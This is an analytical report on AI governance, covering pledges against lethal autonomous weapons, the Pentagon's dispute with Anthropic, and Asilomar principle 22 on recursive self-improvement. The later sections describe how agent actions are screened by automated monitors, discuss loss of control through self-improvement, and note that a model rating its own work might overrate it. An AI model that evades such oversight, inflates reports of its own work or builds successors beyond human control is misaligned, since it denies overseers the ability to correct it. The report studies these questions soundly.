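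The letter asked governments to act. Three years later, the signatories of a new pledge promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, because the laws they wanted did not exist. The pledge's central idea was that the decision to take a human life "should never be delegated to a machine" (Fortune, 2018). Conn (2018) counted more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals among the signatories, including Google DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Elon Musk also signed.

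The pledge is much better drafted than principle 18 because each signatory can keep or break it alone, and two raters would usually agree on what counts as "manufacture" or "trade". "Support" is harder to judge, since it might cover renting computers to a drone maker or publishing a better method of recognising objects in video. The larger weakness is that a pledge binds only those who sign it, and weapons companies had no reason to sign.

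### What the definition leaves out

A lethal autonomous weapon can identify, target and kill a person without a human making or authorising those decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018). The 2015 open letter, reprinted in EDGE3 Technologies' *EDGE3 Signs Open Letter from AI and Robotics Researchers* (2015), gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. The letter does not count cruise missiles as autonomous weapons, or drones whose human operators make all the targeting decisions.

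Both definitions concern the last steps before an attack, but language models mostly do earlier work, such as reading intelligence, drafting plans and suggesting targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are mistakes. An officer spends 20 seconds on each target and catches 20 of the mistakes, so the military attacks 80 wrong targets. Because a human authorised every attack, nobody used an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, and neither principle 18 nor the 2018 pledge clearly applies.

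The phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2015 letter comes closer to covering this case, since 20 seconds hardly seems meaningful. But it is hard to decide what would count as meaningful. An officer might need more time, better information about why the model chose the target, or a real chance to refuse without being blamed for the delay.

Armies already use language models for this earlier work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the US military's uses of Claude. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans make the final decisions. That assurance addresses the question campaigners asked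 in 2015, but not how much the software had already shaped those decisions.

The wording of the early pledges therefore fits armed drones well but language models badly. Principle 18 is also narrow because it addresses only an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, a response by a signatory of the 2015 letter, welcomes the principle but observes that AI is becoming essential to military, economic and political competition in general.

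### Google's four prohibitions

Google went beyond a pledge about autonomous weapons. After employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage, the company decided not to renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June 2018, it published a list of four kinds of AI applications it would not pursue.

| What Google ruled out | Where readers could disagree |
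|---|---|
| Technology that causes or is likely to cause overall harm | Google could still proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. |
| Weapons, and other technology whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | Software that analyses drone footage can have several purposes. |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Governments disagree about what the norms are. |
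| Technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | A harmful system can have a lawful purpose. |

Only the second category is close to a precise ban, and even it didn't clearly forbid Maven. Google had described the project as non-offensive, and analysing footage injures people at most indirectly. The company also said it would keep working with militaries on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

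In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. Google also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been the deciding factor.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed all four prohibitions. In a blog post explaining the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that protects people and supports national security. In the new principles, Google still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it no longer named anything it would refuse to build.

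The argument about democracies is a reasonable case for changing the weapons clause. Someone who thinks Ukraine should be able to defend itself may well want good engineers to help. The argument does much less to justify dropping the clause on surveillance, since a democracy can lead without technology that violates accepted norms. Human Rights Watch argued that the change showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would probably now work on technology that can kill people directly.

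Hassabis had signed the 2018 pledge, and he remained a signatory when Google adopted its new principles. The pledge and the principles are compatible if Google builds only weapons that leave a person to decide whether to kill, but neither document explains how they fit together.

In February 2026, more than 100 Google workers wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for limits on the military's use of its Gemini models, according to Fortune (2026). Thousands of workers had protested eight years earlier, and Google responded by publishing a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons.

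### Two quieter changes

*Time* reported that when DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a stricter promise that Google would never use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts because they were concerned that the technology was reaching armies through Google's cloud business. The 2014 terms were private, so outsiders can't check what Google agreed to or whether anyone released it from the agreement.

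Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's public usage policy banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then rewrote the policy, keeping a ban on using its service to develop or use weapons but removing the words "military and warfare". *The Intercept* reported the deletion two days later. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules that people could apply widely, and gave cybersecurity work with the Pentagon's research agency as an example of military use it thought beneficial.

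The old ban was too broad, since it would have stopped an army hospital from using ChatGPT to draft a letter. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would work with Anduril, a defence company, on systems for detecting and countering hostile drones. The new rule leaves open whether this counts as helping develop a weapon, which depends on how you classify a system that shoots down other machines.

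### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic is the best test of whether a company would keep its limits on military use, because keeping them became expensive. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction on military use and accept "all lawful uses" instead.

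Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two:

- **Mass surveillance of Americans.** Amodei argued that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.
- **Lethal autonomous warfare.** Amodei thought that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human.

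On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei observed that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. He refused on the 26th. The company told reporters that the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either use (Fortune, 2026).

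The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to exclude suppliers on security grounds. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March and presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

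Anthropic's limit on weapons was narrower than the 2018 pledge. Amodei wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. The 2018 pledge ruled out such an offer, because that help would be taking part in the weapons' development. Anthropic's objection would also weaken as the models improved, whereas the 2018 signatories objected to letting any machine decide to kill, however accurate.

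The limits were also only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the limits, so the Pentagon could have broken them without Anthropic knowing, and its compliance remains unproven. It is clearer that Anthropic kept the two limits, because it refused to sign them away when it knew the consequences of refusing.

Hegseth's main argument was that no vendor should have a veto over the military. On this view, elected governments decide how to fight within the law, and a company that dislikes the result should persuade Congress to change the law. The argument is serious, but Hegseth weakened it by telling Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, since a supplier that the customer can replace has no veto. A supplier would come closer to having one if every leading developer refused the same thing, which is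 more or less what the 2018 signatories hoped for.

### The court rulings

The two courts reached opposite results under different laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the ruling of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A narrower military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
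| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The government won, 2–1 |
| Was Anthropic a risk? | The government had no articulable basis for expecting sabotage | Yes, because Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves, whatever its motives |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated for criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |

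The rulings are partly compatible, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. They are much harder to reconcile on why the government acted. The California judge noted that officials kept negotiating after the ban and were still discussing work with Anthropic's Mythos model, which would be odd if they suspected the company of sabotage. The D.C. majority accepted the Pentagon's worry that Anthropic might interfere with Claude. The Pentagon was worried partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about a military operation, although Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

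The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could affect any developer that wants to restrict how its product is used. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority decided that this requires no bad intent. Anthropic had said that it has no remote switch for turning Claude off, but the court replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't stay on an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and should not reach a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

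On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that US companies could otherwise face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In mid-November the case was still pending and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

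Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, responded to the ultimatum by saying that people's safety and rights should not depend on a company's internal policy and that lawmakers should write the two limits into law. Hegseth wanted the opposite outcome, but he also thought a company should not decide the question.

### The Geneva talks

The international law that the 2015 signatories asked for is still a long way off. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and requires all of them to agree. In 2023 they asked an expert group to write "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 countries were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).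 That month all 128 accepted a non-binding document, which The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) described as the most substantial progress in over a decade.

On 21 November, after a week of talks, countries agreed to develop an international instrument over the next two years. Delegates argued for hours over a few words. Some countries refused to "negotiate" an instrument but would "elaborate" one, the conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expected the work to settle which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which states may use under certain rules.

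The agreement does not settle whether the resulting instrument will be binding. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. According to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the Swiss government called the result a significant step forward, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions seem fair, since the countries have never before agreed to draft an instrument, and any one of them can still block it.

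Some observers want to move the talks to a forum where a few countries can't block the rest. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in the 1990s and got a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would bind many countries but not the ones most likely to race to build the weapons.

Militaries are meanwhile moving ahead with AI. Governments met in Geneva amid alarm over autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, told reporters that such technology was already on the battlefield, including AI that helps with targeting, according to The New Indian Express. In a section of his January 2026 AI strategy headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause, like the one Anthropic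 refused, into every contract for AI services.

Principle 18 does badly on compliance, because the arms race it warned against is under way. It does better on uptake, since 128 governments are now working on AI weapons. But the principle probably deserves little of the credit, because campaigners had been pressing governments on the issue since before the Asilomar conference.

### Did the exact pledges fail?

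Google and OpenAI both dropped exact wording when military work became more attractive, which could suggest that exact pledges don't work. Google's list lasted six years and eight months, and no court or regulator penalised the company for removing it. The list appears to have prevented little in that time. Google decided to leave Maven because of the protest, before it published the list, and it had another reason besides the list for leaving the JEDI competition. Perhaps a company keeps such a promise only while it has little reason to break it, and the public feels safer than it should in the meantime.

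The alternative is to judge the pledges by what happened when the companies dropped them. Anyone could compare the old and new versions of Google's page and see that four prohibitions were gone. Two senior executives had to give reasons in public, and critics could check those reasons against each clause. A reporter found OpenAI's deletion within two days. By contrast, nobody outside Google can say whether or when the company stopped honouring the DeepMind terms. The wording of principle 18 has not changed since 2017, and no signatory has had to explain a change of mind, even though armies have bought the weapons.

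This second reading fits the evidence better, because the vague and private promises were no better at restraining anyone and told the public less. But being visible didn't make the pledges strong. Google kept its new policy after a few days of criticism. The warning would have been more useful if legislators had acted on it, and Congress had nearly seven years to turn the weapons clause into law while one of the largest developers said it could accept that restriction.

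Anthropic's exact limit gave the company something definite to refuse, and it was still defending that limit in court nine months later, so companies don't always abandon exact pledges under pressure. But the exact wording also let the Pentagon identify which words to demand that Anthropic delete. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a developer that wants military contracts may decide it is safer never to put such a limit in writing.

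## Limits on AI that improves AI

Asilomar principle 22 concerns what developers do with AI inside their own companies, whereas the limits that Anthropic defended in court concern what a customer does with a model. The principle requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". The drafters wrote "must" instead of their usual "should", so they probably meant the requirement to be firm.

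Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems improving AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the making of the next.

### From Good to Bostrom

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) begins with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

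Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later popularised the term RSI. In Yudkowsky's version, a program rewrites its own source code and so becomes better at rewriting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then put the idea into a rough formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system supplies most of it. After that, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, and growth can become very fast unless recalcitrance rises too.

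The Asilomar workshop's research on "robust self-modification" fits the idea of one system rewriting itself. Good's older idea, in which one machine designs the next, was closer to what happened. Researchers now try to measure who supplies the effort to improve AI, a question Bostrom raised.

### What the companies have automated

Engineers improve language models by writing training code, running experiments and training a new model. The models don't improve themselves by editing their own billions of parameters, but AI has taken over parts of the engineers' process one task at a time.

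In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which a Gemini model proposes algorithms and an automatic test keeps the better ones. DeepMind used it on data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training. In February 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had played an important part in its own creation, and that early versions had helped monitor and debug the training. *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (虎嗅网, 2026), an overview on a Chinese business site, classes such cases as partial or weak recursive self-improvement (RSI). *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that by September the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments.

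Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports results on several parts of the work and most of the limits in the last column.

| Work | What Claude did | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, against a low single-digit share before February 2025 | The figure counts lines, not their value. |
| Speeding up a small training program | Made it about 52 times faster in April 2026, against 3 times a year before; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times | The result depends on how slow the original code was. |
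| Finding out how a weak model can supervise a stronger one | Agents closed 97% of the performance gap in 800 hours of combined running time; two researchers closed 23% in about a week | People chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. |
| Choosing the next step in a research session | Beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time | Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Where the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time. |

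Anthropic defines full recursive self-improvement as a system that can design and develop its own successor without people. It acknowledges that people are still much better than AI at choosing which problems to work on. But it argues that this may not hold progress back for long, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well.

The share of code written by AI is the most quoted figure and probably the least informative. It passed 90% in September 2026, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had guessed in October 2025 that even 90% would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. Anthropic says its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026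 as in 2024, and that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### "Designed to", "rapidly" and "strict"

Principle 22 was clearly prescient, though its wording has aged less well. In 2017 "no takeoff" was still a respectable position, but the heads of the leading companies now discuss self-improvement as a practical problem.

The phrase "designed to" causes the most trouble in this principle. If it covers only systems built specifically to improve AI, it misses the most important case, in which Anthropic trained Claude to be good at programming and research in general and its staff then used Claude to build the next Claude. Extending the principle to any model that helps make another would include a lot of harmless work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for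 the next (Fortune, *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'*, 2026). According to the same article, some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for full autonomy.

The narrow reading may matter less over time, because companies have begun to build systems designed to improve AI, such as automated AI researchers. OpenAI announced in September that it had developed an automated "research intern".

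The principle doesn't attach a number to "rapidly increasing", so two raters could easily disagree about whether a doubling of the pace is rapid. But "could lead to" was a good choice of words, because it makes the principle apply before anyone has observed an acceleration. "Quantity" has also lasted well. A company can start thousands of copies of a language model, and agents now hand work to other agents, which few readers in 2017 would have had in mind.

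Anthropic's figures on how it oversees its agents illustrate why "strict" is hard to apply. Software checks actions before the agents carry them out, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion actions it checked. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes the 50 or so most urgent to people. Two auditors could disagree about whether this is strict, because software checks so much of the agents' work but people read only about one flagged transcript in 2,000. The controls are real, so Anthropic at least partly complies, but the principle provides no way to settle that disagreement.

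### What the 26% measures

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this share as one of three measures that would let the public follow the process, along with how well people oversee agents and how a company divides its computing power.

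A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

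"Led", the second-highest level, means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work with full autonomy on any of the tasks, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work.

Much of the evidence about Claude therefore came from Claude itself, and Anthropic chose the tasks. If Claude overrates its own work, that would raise the figure. The same bias would also have raised the February figure, so the increase is probably better evidence than the later figure alone, provided Anthropic used the same method both times.

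### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before. A job that used to take one day now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k* days, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It shows how strongly the work left to people limits the total.

| Share done by AI | AI twice as fast | AI five times as fast | AI takes no time |
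|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.57 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 4.81 | 100 |

If *p* were 26%, even an infinitely fast Claude could make Anthropic's research only 1.35 times faster. But the 26% is the share of work that Claude led, not the share of time it saved. People still spend time supervising the tasks that Claude leads, and Anthropic has found that human code review is now a bottleneck. Some of the tasks save no time because nobody would have done them otherwise. A training run also takes just as long on the same chips when Claude starts it. All this makes 1.35 too high, but the 26% also leaves out the tasks that people lead and Claude speeds up, which would raise the estimate.

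An outside estimate suggests that the second effect is large. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, AI would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8, well above the 1.35 limit. One combination in the table that comes close to 1.8 is AI doubling the speed of 90% of the work.

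That comparison relies on an uncertain estimate, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

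Researchers who work faster don't speed up progress by the same amount, since experiments also need chips. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median response was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would without AI. The company thought the true figure was lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling AI progress would take researchers who work about five times as fast. Anthropic had put the requirement at roughly ten times the gain it observed. The same survey can therefore look alarming or routine, depending on which estimate is used.

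### Why a threshold should come early

The table also shows that the speed-up grows faster as AI's share of the work rises. If AI does its share instantly, raising that share from 26% to 27% adds less than 0.02 to the speed-up, while raising it from 90% to 91% adds 1.1. Research may therefore speed up only modestly for a long time and then very quickly. A rule triggered only by an unmistakable jump in the pace of research would take effect when people do little of the work and have little time to react.

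Measurement adds its own delay. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Learning four months later that a threshold may have been crossed isn't much use if the share of work AI leads can rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

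An early threshold will produce false alarms. Developers could tolerate these if the first step were easy, such as telling a regulator which research tasks AI now leads, and if more demanding steps came only at higher levels.

### Anthropic's research thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first serious attempt to turn something like principle 22 into a rule, although no document shows that the company took the idea from Asilomar. Williams and Freund describe how the February 2026 rewrite changed the policy's thresholds for AI research.

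| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | A model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | None |
| Second threshold | A model that can dramatically accelerate effective scaling | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| What follows | At the first threshold, an "affirmative case" that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Work on the relevant goals in its safety roadmap; the "strong argument" is now only a recommendation to the whole industry |

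The arithmetic above implies that Anthropic removed the more useful warning threshold. AI could cross the old threshold, taking over an entry-level researcher's job, while people still do most of the work, whereas the pace of progress would clearly change only later. The old threshold also had a flaw, because a model could greatly speed up research without fully automating anyone's job. METR (2026) raised a similar problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found the argument inadequately supported, partly because it didn't account for acceleration that comes before full automation.

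Although the new threshold is numerical, whether progress passes it depends on the starting point. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's doubling is relative to the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Multiplying the two gives a pace nearly four times that of the years before April 2024, which would pass the threshold comfortably. But Anthropic counts only progress attributable to AI, and the first acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, not with AI taking over research. Applying the threshold therefore requires an estimate of how fast the company would have moved without Claude, and METR called this part tentative.

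Anthropic told investors in its listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Under version 3.0, the company would then have to pursue its nonbinding roadmap goals, so the warning may well be timely but change very little.

### Waiting periods

In his November essay, Amodei proposed "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI). He accepted that companies have long used models for mundane jobs like filtering data, and wanted a principled line between that and a model that builds its successor without human understanding. He suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

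Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving future models. The wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are also moving to safety work.

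If each generation of AI had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most six such generations a year, however good the AI became. A 90-day wait would allow four, and a 14-day wait 26. The limit would hardly affect a developer that trains two big models a year, but it would slow one whose AI has started to produce a successor every week.

The weakness is that researchers can keep working with the previous AI model during the wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so even his legal version falls well short of that. The result depends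 on one takeoff model, but you would expect a small gain if the previous AI model is only slightly worse than the new one.

Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reached a similar conclusion with a rough calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Häggström supposes that Anthropic loses control after six more generations and that no progress happens during the waits. Anthropic's promised wait of 14 days per generation would then delay the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström regards both assumptions as generous, and thinks a company that may be on track to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

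The 14-day promise is much better drafted than principle 22. It specifies a number of days, a starting point and a forbidden act, so an embedded evaluator could check the company's records for breaches. Two phrases still need work, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and "research aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models is hard to separate from other research. If Claude finds a fault whose repair would make training both safer and faster, two raters might well disagree about whether the rule allowed the work.

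### Drawing the line by set-up

A waiting period treats every frontier model alike. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Jackson tries to separate ordinary development work from the real thing, and to identify the configurations that need extra protection. "Configuration" is a more useful word than "designed" because the same model can be a harmless coding assistant in one set-up and, in another, part of a loop that proposes, runs and judges its own changes. What the model can access and who has to approve its work matter more than what its designers intended.

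The article on 虎嗅网 offers a worked-out scheme of this kind, with five levels.

| Level | What the AI does | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated running and stored logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes structures | Limited access to resources, and outside tests |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | Special licence and continuous audit |
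| 5 | Full RSI | No unsupervised development; international assessment of every experiment |

The scheme also separates the steps of the loop, so the system that proposes a change can't approve it. Anthropic's use of one Claude to rate another's work would be a borderline case, because the rater is a separate copy but probably misses many of the same errors.

A developer could apply most of these levels without settling whether "true" RSI has begun. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is the hard one to draw because, as with Anthropic's 26%, it is unclear whether "most of the research process" should be measured by tasks, hours or importance.

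### The demand for limits now

The Future of Life Institute no longer thinks that strict controls are enough. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), responded on 28 September to heads of state who had called for control of frontier models. He urged countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. He credited the demand to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief.

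The Future of Life Institute went further on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) promoted a statement against Anthropic signed by Steven Pinker and a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI, among others. Max Tegmark accused Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement (RSI) while presenting it to investors as a "competitive advantage". Anthony Aguirre wanted the company to stop pursuing RSI immediately and push for laws that would also bind its competitors.

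The charge that Anthropic has been inconsistent is partly fair. In 2023 it pitched a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" to investors, and it now says companies should pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, if at all. But disclosing a risk to investors isn't hypocritical, because a company has to do so when it sells shares. The institute also cites METR's near-doubling without giving the wide range around it.

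Principle 22 let developers build self-improving systems under strict controls. Two of the people behind the Asilomar conference now want development to stop until those controls exist. They have kept the principle's wording, but this demand is considerably stronger, which suggests that they no longer trust companies to decide what "strict" means.

### Objections to limits

Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would gain ground, the same reason it gave for dropping its promise to pause. A joint slowdown would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and prove that they had stopped, which would be hard to verify because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

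Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for predicting where recursive self-improvement leads, and analyses whether to start it when another party faces the same choice. An example with invented numbers shows why the choice is hard. A company thinks its own attempt would end in disaster 10% of the time and its rival's 20% of the time. If the company holds back, the rival starts with probability *q*, so the risk is 0.2*q*. Holding back is safer only if *q* is below one half. If the rival makes the same calculation about the company, both may start, each believing that it has reduced the danger. A waiting period that binds both would avoid some of this danger, because neither would have to guess what the other will do.

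Some critics doubt that companies would ever accept a slowdown. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, saw "zero chance" of one and didn't think that Anthropic's June appeal was sincere, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Anthropic has since delayed a model and adopted the 14-day wait, which is weak evidence against his view. Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, goes further and calls fear of recursive self-improvement an unfounded panic.

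A more cautious group expects automation to continue, but slowly. Thickstun told the Associated Press that attempts to have models train new AI systems had brought minor improvements, not big creative leaps. The investor Ben Horowitz said in October that four conditions for models to build better successors remained unmet, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). Anthropic describes a future in which the trend stalls, either because more data and computing power don't produce good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short, but considers this unlikely.

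Amdahl's law supports this group's view as long as some human step remains that AI can't speed up. If people still do 10% of the work, research can go at most ten times faster. But METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and even a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous. The disagreement is mainly about whether judgement will take longer to automate than coding did. In Anthropic's test of next steps, Claude's success rate rose from 51% to 64% in five months, which is a slight reason to think it won't.

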